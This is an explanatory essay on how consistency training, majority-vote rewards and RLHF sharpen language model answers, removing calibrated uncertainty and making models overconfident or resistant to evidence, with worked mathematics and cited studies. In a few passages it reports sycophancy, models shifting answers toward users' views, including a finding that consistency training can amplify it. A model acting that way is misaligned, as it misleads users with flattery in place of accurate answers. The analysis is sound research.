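# How training for consistency can make language models uniform and dogmatic

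## Consistency, calibration and openness to evidence

Consistency training is any training that rewards a language model for giving matching outputs, or having matching internal states, across related inputs or repeated samples. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) notes in its definition that this needs no labeled correct answers; the training signal comes from the model's agreement with itself. Developers use it to stop a model from changing its answer because a user reworded the question or hinted at a preferred reply.

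Some of the variation in a model's answers shows how sure the model is, or how many good answers exist. Training that rewards consistency can remove this variation along with the noise. Without that information, a model may give the same answer every time, with more confidence than its accuracy warrants, and keep that answer when given evidence against it. Preference training, the usual way of making a model helpful, can also narrow a model's answers, even though consistency is not its goal.

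### Answers as probabilities

A language model takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To produce an answer, a program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers on different runs. A setting called temperature controls how random the picks are. At a temperature of 1, the program follows the model's probabilities exactly, and near 0 it almost always picks the most likely token.

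Suppose a model answers a question with A on 70% of runs and B on 30%. The same answer can be worded in many ways, so responses with the same meaning must be counted together. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 responses to each question, reduced each to a short canonical answer (so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one), and took the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. In the example above, that confidence is 70%.

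Entropy measures how spread out the answers are: H = −Σ p(y) ln p(y), summed over the answers y. It is 0.61 for the 70/30 split, 0.69 for an even split between two answers, and zero for a model that always gives the same answer. KL divergence measures how much one set of probabilities, p, differs from another, q: KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) ln [p(y)/q(y)]. It is zero only when the two are identical. If a model moved from 70/30 to 99/1, the KL divergence of its new probabilities from its original ones would be 0.31.

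Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right across a set of questions, not on a single one. For example, when a calibrated model has 70% confidence in its favored answer, that answer is right on 70% of such questions.

The probabilities come from training in stages. Pre-training teaches the model to predict the next token in a vast body of text, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. This produces a base model, and all later training is called post-training. Supervised fine-tuning applies the same loss to example prompts with good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and training raises the probability of responses that the reward model scores highly. A KL penalty usually limits how far the language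 model moves from a reference copy.

Pre-training favors calibration as a side effect of minimizing the loss. If a model is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 70%, shifting some probability away from its favored answers on those questions would lower the loss. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that long pre-training should find such easy improvements, provided the model can predict the spread of its own answers before it starts writing. Their more than 650 evaluations fit this account. Nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, while many post-trained models were not, and those were typically overconfident. Base models that reasoned step by step through mathematics were underconfident, so post-training is not the only cause of poor calibration. Test scores may not reveal the problem either, since *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*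 (2026) points to cases where instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration while accuracy improved. It adds that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, which rewards guessing.

### Why developers want consistency

Rewording a question often changes a language model's answer. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tested a range of models on paraphrased benchmark questions and found that, on average, 15% to 30% of questions drew two or more different answers from the same model. A model's benchmark score therefore depends partly on how the questions are worded.

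The newest models are much steadier, at least on simple choices. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models either a sure payment or a 50% chance of 20 units of play money, to find the sure amount that each model treated as equal to the gamble. They then rewrote the prompt in 37 ways without changing its content. Across the steadiest 80% of these rewrites, the amount did not change for GPT-5.6 Sol or Grok 4.6, and it changed by as much as 0.86 units for Claude Opus 5.

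Sycophancy is a more troublesome inconsistency, in which a model shifts its answer toward what the user appears to believe or want. Preference training can encourage this because people tend to like being agreed with. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o after users complained about its flattery.

Models can also be inconsistent simply because they are unreliable. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, and arranged them in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when the score required them to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family. An assistant that fails one family in seven is awkward to build into an automatic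 process. This failure rate overstates the problem in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only seed questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong.

The exam rewards answering correctly every time, which is stricter than rewarding consistent answers. A model that gave the same wrong answer to every variant in a family would score zero on the exam, but it would get a perfect score on a consistency objective that doesn't use correct labels.

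### Scoring answers in groups

*Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes many of these failures to the way supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning score each response on its own. A sycophantic reply can look sensible on its own, and the fault appears only when we compare it with the reply the same model gives to a user with the opposite opinion.

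Pres and colleagues therefore propose to score related input-output pairs together. For two related inputs, x₁ and x₂, the model samples outputs y₁ and y₂. A consistency function φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂) returns 0 if the outputs stand in the required relation and −1 if they do not, and developers train the model to raise the function's average. They can impose consistency as a hard constraint, add the function to the ordinary objective with a weight λ, or pull the model toward the nearest set of probabilities that satisfies the constraint.

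The framework has two main families of requirement, invariance and equivariance. Invariance means that a change g to the input should leave the output the same, so f(g(x)) = f(x). This applies to paraphrases, and to avoiding sycophancy when the user's opinion has no bearing on the question. Bias-augmented consistency training, for example, teaches a model to ignore misleading hints. Equivariance means that a change to the input should produce a corresponding change in the output, so f(g(x)) = g′(f(x)). In the framework's example, a model that has just learned that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan should now reject the statement that the Meiji era fell in Japan's feudal period, along with anything else that contradicts the new fact. Consistency in this wide sense includes revising beliefs properly, so the charge of dogmatism applies mainly to objectives that require only invariance.

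The case for optimizing φ is largely practical. Judging whether two answers agree is easier than producing a correct one, and a language model can do this at scale. Public text is running low, and sycophancy and sensitivity to wording have persisted through years of scaling. Pres and colleagues also expect consistent models to be more predictable and easier to audit.

Pres and colleagues warn that a consistency score can have degenerate solutions, such as a model so cautious that it never says anything it could contradict. In the extreme case, the model gives the same answer to every question. Africa and Mani found that consistency training can also amplify sycophancy in models built to display it. Pres and colleagues recommend training for consistency jointly with an objective that rewards helpful and specific answers, or adding consistency training late, with a penalty for moving too far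 from the earlier model. They do not want perfectly consistent models, and they call it an open empirical question when consistency brings robustness and when it brings "harmful rigidity".

The remedies seem to me aimed at the wrong end of the problem.

A reward for helpful, specific answers rules out the constant solution, but it does not preserve a 70/30 split that reflected real uncertainty, and RLHF itself disturbs calibration. Pres and colleagues do include calibration among their objectives, defined as agreement between a model's stated confidence and its success rate on repeated samples. They note that this objective, unlike their others, needs an outside source of truth.

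The framework also leaves open what "the same output" means. For paraphrases, Pres and colleagues ask that the two sampled answers be equivalent. For users of different backgrounds, they ask that the model's probabilities be about equal. A model that answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time under both wordings of a question meets the second standard, but it fails the first whenever one sample is A and the other is B.

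### Noise, uncertainty and plurality

Two samples that disagree do not show why they disagree. The cause may be noise, as when a model favors A if the options come in one order and B if they come in another. Removing this noise is usually beneficial, with no downside. One exception is when researchers use models as stand-ins for survey respondents, because people are noisy too. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) found that people agreed with themselves across paraphrases about 85% of the time, while eight of nine models did so 100% of the time. The benchmark's target is the human rate, so a perfectly consistent model misses it.

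The disagreement may instead reflect uncertainty about a single correct answer. If A is a date that the model has learned imperfectly, the 70/30 split fairly represents that uncertainty. Someone who samples the question ten times can see that the answers vary and look the date up. Training that pushes A to 99% overwrites the original probabilities. Setting the temperature near 0 only hides the split from the person sampling answers, and a developer can still read the probabilities from the model.

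Or the question may have several valid answers. No name for a cat is objectively the best, so there is no truth for the 70% to match, and a model that always proposes the same name is just less useful. The right amount of variety depends on the task. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) sorts tasks into eight categories according to which differences a user would find meaningful. In a story, these are differences in things such as plot, genre and setting, more than in vocabulary. Some categories cover tasks where one expects the same answer each time.

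### Four measurements

Diversity within a prompt is how much a model's answers vary when the same prompt is repeated, and sensitivity across prompts is how much they shift when the wording changes. The two can look identical in pooled data. Suppose a researcher asks a question in ten wordings, and 70% of all the answers are A and the rest are B. One model might split 70/30 on every wording. Another might always answer A to seven of the wordings and B to the other three. Only the first model is uncertain about the question, because the wording fully determines the second model's answers.

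An identity from information theory separates the two. If Y is the answer, x the question and θ its wording, then H(Y | x) = H(Y | x, θ) + I(Y; θ | x). The total entropy equals the average entropy within a wording plus the information that the wording gives about the answer (the part between wordings). Both of the imagined models have a total of 0.61, which lies entirely within wordings for the undecided model and entirely between them for the phrasing-driven one. Ideal paraphrase training would remove only the part between wordings. The identity works only once the answers have been sorted into distinct classes, and Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) object in *Mapping from Meaning* that this ignores similarities between answers in different classes. Their measure turns each answer into a vector of numbers and splits the variance of those vectors into a part within wordings and a part between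 them.

Measuring calibration also requires the true answers. Cox and colleagues use the word slightly differently, to mean how well a model's uncertainty separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Their measure depends only on how the answers rank by confidence, so a model can do well on it and still be badly overconfident, because inflating every confidence without changing the order leaves the result the same.

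To test whether a model updates on evidence, researchers have to measure its answer, give it relevant information, and measure its answer again. The other three measurements don't require giving the model new information.

A model can have one of these properties without another. Suppose there are a hundred questions like the running example, and that A is right on 70 of them and B on the other 30.

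- A consistent and calibrated model splits 70/30 on every wording of every question. Its confidence matches its record. A single draw from it is right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).
- A consistent and dogmatic model answers A 99% of the time on every wording. Its confidence exceeds its record by 29 points, yet a single draw is right almost 70% of the time. It knows nothing that the calibrated model does not, and it scores better on an ordinary benchmark.
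- A varied and badly calibrated model also splits 70/30, but on a different set of questions, where A is right only 40 times in a hundred. Its answers vary plenty, and the variation is a poor guide to the truth.

Suppose both models then see evidence that is seven times as likely if B is true as if A is true. By Bayes' rule, the calibrated model's odds on A should fall from 7:3 to 7:21, a probability of 25%, and it should switch to B. The 99% model, applying the same rule correctly, should fall only to 93%. Excess confidence is therefore enough to make a model resistant to evidence. A model could also be resistant because it fails to update, starting at a well-calibrated 70% and staying there after reading the evidence.

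### Drift and rigidity

Drift is a change of answer caused by something irrelevant, such as wording, social pressure or the length of a conversation. Rigidity is a failure to change an answer enough, or at all, in response to relevant evidence. If a model abandons answer A when the user writes "I'd have guessed B", it has drifted. If it keeps A after the user pastes in a reliable record showing B, it is rigid. On a test that only counts changed answers, a model scores better whether it stops drifting or becomes rigid.

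Many real cases fall in between. A user who says that she is a specialist in the subject and that the answer is B has offered some evidence, and the model should shift partway toward B. The sycophancy objective that Pres and colleagues define compares prompts that mean the same and differ only in the preference the user reveals, and it penalizes any difference in the answers. This is sound when the preference is not evidence about the correct answer. If developers build training pairs in which it is evidence, the model learns to disregard testimony.

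Mikaelson and colleagues found that some of the models that held firm under rewording, including GPT-5.6 Sol, also took surprisingly little account of what was at stake, including legal constraints, and treated each scenario as an expected-value calculation. Claude Opus 5 responded more to the setting, but it was also the least steady of the four current models under irrelevant changes. Mikaelson and colleagues consider steadiness under trivial rewording desirable, but they are less sure that models should behave uniformly across contexts, and they worry about models becoming "stubbornly risk neutral". They attribute the pattern to a habit of maximizing expected value. Because they compared only a few released models that differ in many ways, their results don't show whether consistency training played any part.

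## What consistency losses reward, worked out mathematically

A loss is a number that training lowers, and its optimum is the behavior that makes that number as low as possible. Two consistency losses with similar descriptions can have different optima. For example, one can leave a 70/30 split in a model's answers unchanged while the other removes it. Where no paper is named, the calculations below are original and follow from the definitions by ordinary algebra.

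### Matching two distributions

Suppose a model gives answer A with probability p under one wording of a question and q under another. Distribution matching trains the model to make the two sets of probabilities equal, usually by minimizing the KL divergence between them. This loss is zero whether the model splits 70/30 on both wordings or 99/1 on both, so the model does not need to be confident to minimize it.

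Requiring consistency also doesn't determine which probabilities the two wordings should both produce. Suppose the model gives answer A 99% under the first wording and 50% under the second, and gives B the rest. Training both toward the average of these two distributions, p and q, gives A 74.5%. Training both toward the distribution m that minimizes KL(m‖p) + KL(m‖q) gives A 91%. This m is the geometric mean of p and q, rescaled to add up to 1. It gives A more than the average does because B's 1% under the first wording lowers B's geometric mean.

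Training toward the plain average preserves more of the model's uncertainty. The model from the previous section always answers A to seven of ten wordings and B to the other three. Training every wording toward the average makes the model answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time on all ten. The total entropy is still 0.61, but all of it is now within wordings, so a user can see it by asking again with the same wording.

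The weakness of distribution matching is that it compares only wordings of the same question, so a model that answers "Yes" to every question also has zero loss. Some training runs have ended in this constant solution. It is one of infinitely many optima, including the honest one, and all of them have the same consistency loss. Pres and colleagues therefore want an ordinary training objective alongside the consistency loss.

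### Rewarding agreement between samples

Sample agreement is the probability that two answers drawn independently from the model are the same. If the model answers A with probability p and B otherwise, agreement is p² + (1 − p)². This equals 0.50 for an even split, 0.58 at p = 0.7, 0.98 at p = 0.99 and 1 at certainty. The slope, 4p − 2, is positive whenever A is more likely than B, so raising agreement always means making the more likely answer even more likely. With more than two answers, agreement is the sum of their squared probabilities, which reaches 1 only when one answer has probability 1.

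The same incentive exists when the two samples come from different wordings of a question. If the model answers A with probability p on the first wording and q on the second, the samples agree with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which has slope 2q − 1 in p. So whenever q is above 1/2, the model maximizes agreement by always answering A on the first wording. The paraphrase objective that Pres and colleagues define has this form, so a model that splits 70/30 on both wordings averages −0.42 on it, while one that always gives the same answer scores 0.

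When two wordings favor opposite answers, both tend to end up at the answer the more confident one favors. Suppose the first wording gives A a probability of 90% and the second gives it 40%. The slope is −0.2 for the first and +0.8 for the second, so training mostly moves the second, and both settle on A. This happens whether or not the first wording was more accurate.

*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) follows this process over time for a single question. The reward for an answer is the chance that another sample agrees with it, which is the answer's own probability. Training raises the probability of answers whose reward is above average and lowers the rest. If three answers have probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%, the average reward is 0.345, so at first the second answer gains a little too. But in one standard version of the gradient, the first answer always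 grows faster, and the average reward eventually exceeds the second answer's probability, which then falls. Hwang and Hwang prove that, unless something counteracts this, training from almost every starting point ends with the answer that was most probable at the start.

### Training on the model's own answers

Developers commonly teach a model to ignore misleading hints by having it answer a question without the hint (the clean prompt), then fine-tuning it to give the same answer when the hint is present. The effect on the model's uncertainty depends on how they choose the training target.

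Let p be the probability of A on the clean prompt and q its probability on the prompt with the hint. If the developers sample targets at temperature 1, the average loss is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), which equals the entropy of the clean answers plus KL(p‖q). Only the KL term depends on q, and it reaches its minimum of zero at q = p. The loss is therefore lowest when the model gives the same 70/30 split on the hinted prompt as on the clean one.

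If the developers instead take the most likely answer, the target is always A and the optimum is q = 1. Majority votes fall in between. A vote among five samples picks A 84% of the time and a vote among fifteen picks it 95% of the time, so the model learns to give A at those rates. Lowering the temperature has a similar effect. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of A rises from 70% to 84% if the answer is one token long.

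Sampling at temperature 1 is less safe in practice than in the formula. Developers often draw one target per prompt and train on it several times. A model with enough capacity can memorize that the target was A for one question and B for another, and become certain of both. The split between A and B survives only if the model cannot tell such questions apart, or if the developers keep drawing fresh samples. Repeated rounds of training also make answers less varied. If each round fits the model to N samples from the previous one, the expected chance that two answers differ falls by 1/N of its value per round. With ten samples per round, it drops from 0.42 to about 0.15 after ten rounds.

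Filtering is worse. According to Pres and colleagues, the most common recipe in earlier work is to generate answers, keep the ones that pass a consistency check and fine-tune on those. Suppose the check requires the answers to two wordings of a question to match, and the model gives answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time for each wording. Both samples are A 49% of the time and both are B 9% of the time, so A makes up 84% of the surviving data. Each round squares the odds of A. Its share reaches 97% after two rounds and 99.9% after three, even though every training answer was sampled from the model itself.

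*Self-CTRL* (2026), which trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for consistency on a task about coins, included a likelihood term as a safeguard to keep the model's output distribution from shifting. By the argument above, such a term protects a 70/30 split if its examples are sampled from the original model at temperature 1, but would push the split toward the majority answer if they were that model's top answers.

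### Majority votes and entropy

Sampling a model many times and taking the most common answer is an old way to make it more accurate. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), in *Certified Self-Consistency*, treat the vote as an estimate of the mode, the answer to which the model gives the highest probability. If the only aim is to match the model's sampled answers as often as possible, the mode is the best choice. Finding it takes roughly 2(p₁ + p₂)/(p₁ − p₂)² × ln(1/ε) samples, where p₁ and p₂ are the top two probabilities and ε is the tolerated chance that the vote misses the mode. The number rises as the lead narrows. For ε = 0.05, it is about 6 samples when the top two probabilities are 99% and 1%, and about 37 when they are 70% and 30%.

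Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) samples several answers to a question and rewards each one that matches the majority. If the model answers A 70% of the time and B 30%, A nearly always wins the vote in a large group of samples. A then earns 1 and B earns 0, so the optimal policy is to always answer A. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan prove that with a KL penalty, the optimum is the original distribution tilted exponentially toward its mode, so the penalty limits the sharpening without changing its direction. They count the sharpening as a benefit because a sharper model needs fewer samples to certify its majority answer.

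*CITE* (2026), which develops a way to certify a model's most probable answer from a limited number of samples, notes that this answer may be more probable than any single rival but less probable than all of them together. If one answer has 30% and seven others have 10% each, the top answer is more likely wrong than right by the model's own probabilities, yet a majority-vote reward still takes it to 100%.

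Entropy minimization, which rewards a model for low entropy in its answers, has the same endpoints. For two answers, the slope of the entropy is ln[(1 − p)/p], which is negative once A is ahead, so lowering the entropy makes A more likely. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan propose an entropy reward that applies only to the final answers, so that the reasoning can stay varied, but this does nothing to protect a minority answer.

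They also find that on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the model's top answer has a smaller lead on harder problems. This pattern was still visible after training with one of their sharpening rewards, so partial sharpening can leave the ranking of questions by difficulty intact. At the optimum the ranking disappears, because every lead is 100 points.

The usual remedy is exploration, which means adding any term that keeps the probabilities spread out. Hwang and Hwang analyze a term that pulls the n possible answers toward equal probability with strength c, and calculate how large c must be. Below c = 1/n, only states dominated by one answer are stable. Above c = n/[4(n − 1)], every answer ends up equally likely. For ten answers these limits are 0.10 and 0.28, and between them the starting probabilities determine which outcome occurs. The majority-vote reward requires about three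 to four times as much exploration. Raising the sampling temperature changes only how fast the probabilities collapse onto one answer.

Exploration keeps a model's answers varied, but it can erase differences in how strongly the model first favored its leading answer. In Hwang and Hwang's model, a leading answer that survives settles at a share M for which M(1 − M) = c(n − 1)/n, where n is the number of possible answers and c is the strength of exploration. This share doesn't depend on the starting probabilities. Suppose n = 10, c = 0.2, and the other nine answers are equally likely. A leader that began at 40% and one that began at 95% both end at 76%, while a leader that began at 20% fades into an even ten-way split. The amount of variation that remains reflects the developer's choice of c. Hwang and Hwang also prove that exploration which treats all answers alike preserves their order,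 so it cannot move a correct answer ahead of a wrong one that starts out more likely. Doing that requires outside information, such as a verifier.

### A hundred questions

Sharpening can look like plain improvement. Suppose there are 100 questions with two possible answers each. On 60 of them the model gives the right answer with probability 0.6, and on the other 40 with probability 0.3. Full sharpening makes it always right on the first group and always wrong on the second. Pass@8 is the chance that at least one of eight sampled answers is correct.

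| | Before | After full sharpening |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single answer | 48% | 60% |
| Pass@8 | 98% | 60% |
| Average confidence in the favorite answer | 64% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the favorite answer | 60% | 60% |
| Gap between the last two | 4 points | 40 points |
| Average squared error on the right answer | 0.29 | 0.40 |

Single-answer accuracy rises because the first group gains 24 correct answers and the second loses 12. Before training, a user could have reached the same 60% by taking a majority vote over many sampled answers to each question, so training only makes the model give the majority answer in a single sample. The gain also depends on how the questions are split between the two groups. Sharpening would have lowered accuracy if the first group had contained fewer than 43 questions.

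The fall in pass@8 matters to anyone who can check answers, for instance by running a program. Before training, eight samples were very likely to include the right answer to a hard question, but afterward no number of samples will. The pass@8 from before training overstates the model's ability here, because there are only two possible answers and coin flips would score 99.6%. On an open-ended problem, though, a 30% chance of the right answer per sample is very useful to someone who can check.

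The 4-point gap also makes the model look better than it is. Before training, the model is 60% confident on questions where its favorite answer is right and 70% confident where it is wrong, so its confidence is already a bad guide to whether that answer is right. The last row of the table avoids this problem by using a proper scoring rule, a score that is best on average when the stated probabilities are the ones actually believed. The score here is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the right answer. Sharpening still makes the model worse by this measure.

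### Why one method added a confidence term

In contrast-consistent search, confidence had to be added on purpose, whereas the usual worry is that consistency training produces it unintentionally. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) designed the method in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* to find out what a model knows without relying on what it writes. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, without changing the model itself. For each yes-or-no question they made two statements, one answering "Yes" (x⁺) and one "No" (x⁻), and the probe gave each a probability of being true.

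The probabilities p(x⁺) and p(x⁻) should add up to 1, so the first part of the loss is [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]². A probe can bring this to zero by ignoring its input and always returning 0.5. To prevent that, Burns and colleagues added a second part, min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}², which is 0.25 when both probabilities are 0.5 and zero only when at least one of them is zero.

The new term also penalizes uncertainty. A probe that gives a statement 70% and its negation 30% is perfectly consistent, but its penalty is 0.09. At 99% and 1%, the penalty would be 0.0001. Burns and colleagues describe the term as another consistency requirement, the law of excluded middle, by which every statement is either true or false. But a probability of 50% does not violate that law, which holds even for statements whose truth nobody knows. If the probe keeps the first statement at 70%, the total loss is lowest when it gives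 the negation 15%, so the term also pulls the probabilities away from adding up to 1.

This drawback mattered little for Burns and colleagues' purpose, because they used clear-cut questions, such as whether cats are mammals, and needed to know only whether the probe's output was above or below 50%. Averaged over five models, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after an adjustment for bias. The probe's accuracy also varied about half as much from prompt to prompt. If the same term were used to train the model itself, it would push the model's answers toward certainty.

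The confidence term doesn't direct the probe to the truth either. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions. It only has to give x⁺ a probability of 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent, and do the reverse for x⁻. Farquhar and colleagues then added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of movie reviews. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance, and many probes identified the random word perfectly. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes learned to predict her opinion.

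### When invariance goes too far

So far, the related inputs have been versions of the same question. If they are different questions, a loss that rewards invariance trains the model to ignore a difference that matters. Image classifiers provide an example.

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) call a classifier too sensitive if its answer changes when the true label does not, and too invariant if its answer stays the same when the true label changes. To find the second fault, they built a network that can run backward from its outputs to an image. The classifier uses some of these outputs and ignores the rest. They combined the used outputs from one image with the ignored outputs from another, then ran the network in reverse. The result looked like the second image, but the classifier gave it exactly the same probabilities over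 1,000 categories as the first.

Nobody had trained these networks for invariance. Jacobsen and colleagues trace the fault to the standard classification loss, which doesn't reward a network for using more features once a few of them predict the label. They propose adding a second classifier that predicts the label from the ignored outputs, and training the network to make that classifier fail. This forces the relevant information into the outputs used for classification.

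*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) studies networks trained to ignore small changes to an image. Let ε* be the size of the smallest change that turns a picture of a 3 into what people would call a 5. A network trained to ignore all changes up to some limit larger than ε* is guaranteed to call this 5 a 3. With a smaller limit, the network can still be fooled by larger changes that leave the digit the same, such as shifting it sideways. No limit prevents both errors unless the measure of size tracks meaning perfectly. The paper proves that constructing such a measure is as hard as the classification task, because anyone who had one could label a new image by finding its nearest labeled neighbor.

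One network came with a proof that it kept the correct label on at least 87% of test digits under any change up to a fixed size. Tramèr and colleagues altered 100 digits automatically and 50 by hand, staying within that limit, and asked people to label them. The network's labels matched theirs on 63% of the automatically altered digits and 12% of the handmade ones. The proof was valid, but it assumed that no change within the limit could alter which digit the image showed. On the automatically altered digits that people labeled differently from the originals, an ordinary network matched people's labels 51% of the time, more often than any of the five networks compared that were trained to be robust.

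For a language model, the set of rewrites in the training data takes the place of the size limit. Choosing paraphrases for that set may be easy. Choosing hints, opinions and added context is often harder, because a judge has to know a lot about the question to tell whether a remark is evidence. A careless judge will include some evidence in the set, and the model will be trained to ignore it.

### How vision models avoid constant outputs

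Researchers in computer vision encountered the constant solution years before consistency training was applied to language models. They train a network to produce similar embeddings (lists of numbers) for two copies of a photograph that have been cropped and colored differently. A network can do this perfectly by giving every photograph the same embedding.

*VICReg* (Bardes, Ponce and LeCun, 2021) changed the loss so that the constant solution is no longer an optimum. The first term is the usual invariance term, the squared distance between the embeddings of the two copies. The second penalizes any coordinate whose standard deviation across a batch of different photographs falls below 1. A constant has a standard deviation of zero, so it gets the maximum penalty. The third discourages coordinates from varying together, so that the network doesn't repeat the same information in all of them.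 A simple classifier trained on these embeddings reached 73.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories. Researchers still build on the method, as in *Radial-VCReg* (2026).

In *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, Chen and He (2020) changed the training so that the model avoided the constant solution, even though that solution still minimized the loss. Their method, SimSiam, uses a small extra network to predict one copy's embedding from the other's, and treats the embedding being predicted as fixed when computing the update. With this step, called stop-gradient, accuracy was 67.7%. Without it, the loss quickly fell to its minimum, the outputs became constant, and accuracy was 0.1%, which is chance. Chen and He hypothesize that stop-gradient makes training alternate between two simpler problems.

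A VICReg-style term for language models would require answers to differ across questions, which would rule out a model that says "Yes" to everything. The term would not preserve a 70/30 split among answers to a single question, because it measures variation across questions, not across repeated answers to the same one. A model that always answers "Yes" to half the questions and always answers "No" to the other half would satisfy it.

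### From optima to real training

SimSiam shows that a solution can be optimal without training reaching it. The constant solution has the lowest possible loss with or without stop-gradient, but training reaches it only without stop-gradient. Farquhar and colleagues likewise caution that their proof shows a worthless probe can be optimal, not that training will find it. Which optimum training reaches depends on the starting point, the optimizer and the features the network learns most easily.

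The single-question theory also leaves out how questions affect each other. When Hwang and Hwang trained a small language model on 64 multiple-choice questions at once, most of the questions settled on the same letter, and some that had already collapsed onto one letter later switched to another. Neither can happen in their equations, where each question has its own probabilities and the answer that starts out most likely stays most likely.

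*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) offers a partial explanation. A model represents each context as a list of numbers. In the two models Tomihari measured, these lists pointed in broadly similar directions, with average cosine similarities of 0.61 and 0.66 (1 would mean the same direction). When a sampled token earns a reward, one part of the update therefore raises that token's probability in other contexts too. Because the sampled tokens are mostly ones that were already likely, the model becomes more confident. This can happen under any reward, even one unrelated to agreement, so a model trained with both distribution matching and ordinary reinforcement learning can become more confident even though the matching loss neither rewards nor penalizes confidence. The carryover between contexts may also spread a habit of answering "Yes" from some questions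 to the rest, though Tomihari did not test that.

Developers also stop training early, after a limited number of steps and often with a KL penalty. A run that moves a model from 70% to 75% has done little harm, even if the optimum is 100%. The algebra shows which direction the loss pushes a model, but how far the model moves depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and the other training objectives, so researchers have to measure that in trained models.

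## Why preference training narrows answers

RLHF scores each response on its own and has no consistency term, but models trained with it still tend to give similar answers on every run. Much of this narrowing follows from the objective itself, because a model that maximizes it can choose an answer almost every time even when people only mildly prefer that answer.

### From a 60/40 preference to a 98/2 model

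Reward models are usually based on the Bradley-Terry model of choice, which gives each response a reward r and assumes that people prefer A to B with probability e^r(A) / [e^r(A) + e^r(B)]. The difference r(A) - r(B) is then the logarithm of the odds that people prefer A. If 60% of raters prefer A, the difference is ln(60/40), or about 0.41.

Developers then train the language model, π, to maximize its average reward minus a KL penalty:

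E[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the best strategy is to give the highest-reward answer every time. Xiao, Li and colleagues point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) that this holds even if raters prefer that answer by only 51% to 49%. Korbak, Perez and Buckley call this outcome "distribution collapse" in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022).

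With the penalty, the optimum is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof takes one step. Putting the reward inside the logarithm of the KL term turns the objective into −β KL(π‖π*) + β ln Z. Since Z does not depend on π, the objective is highest when the KL divergence is zero, which means π = π*.

Z cancels in the ratio of any two answers' probabilities, so the odds between them are the reference model's odds multiplied by exp(reward difference/β). When 60% of raters prefer A to B, that multiplier is 1.5^(1/β). At β = 0.1 it is about 58, so a model that started out giving A and B equally often ends up giving A 98% of the time. The table shows the optimal probability of A in three cases.

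| β | 60% of raters prefer A, reference gives A 50% | 60% of raters prefer A, reference gives A 10% | Equal rewards, reference gives A 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 14% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 20% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 86% | 90% |
| 0.01 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 90% |

A low β concentrates probability on the answers with the highest reward, while a high β keeps the probabilities close to the reference model's, even when raters prefer other answers. When two answers earn the same reward, β doesn't change their relative probabilities. Whether a given β is low or high depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

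Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian reading explains the first column. The reference model is the prior belief, and exp(r/β) is the weight of the evidence. The raters' 60/40 preference counts once at β = 1, but at β = 0.1 the model updates as if it had seen ten independent, equally strong pieces of evidence.

Giving A nearly every time is harmless if A is plainly the better answer, but harmful if the 60/40 split reflects different tastes or real doubt. Suppose raters cannot tell which of two dates is correct and choose A 60% of the time. The optimal model at β = 0.1 gives A 98% of the time. The extra 38 points come from the choice of β, not from any new evidence about the date.

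Some papers describe the KL penalty as a protection against collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that it "prevents mode collapse", in the sense that every answer the reference model can give keeps a probability above zero. This guarantee is correct but weak, because at β = 0.01 the answer that 40% of raters preferred keeps a probability of about 2 in a billion billion. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) shows that the RLHF optimum also solves a different problem, which is to reach a given average reward while moving as little as possible from the reference model. That problem doesn't require the model to cover all the acceptable answers.

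### Why better optimization does not help

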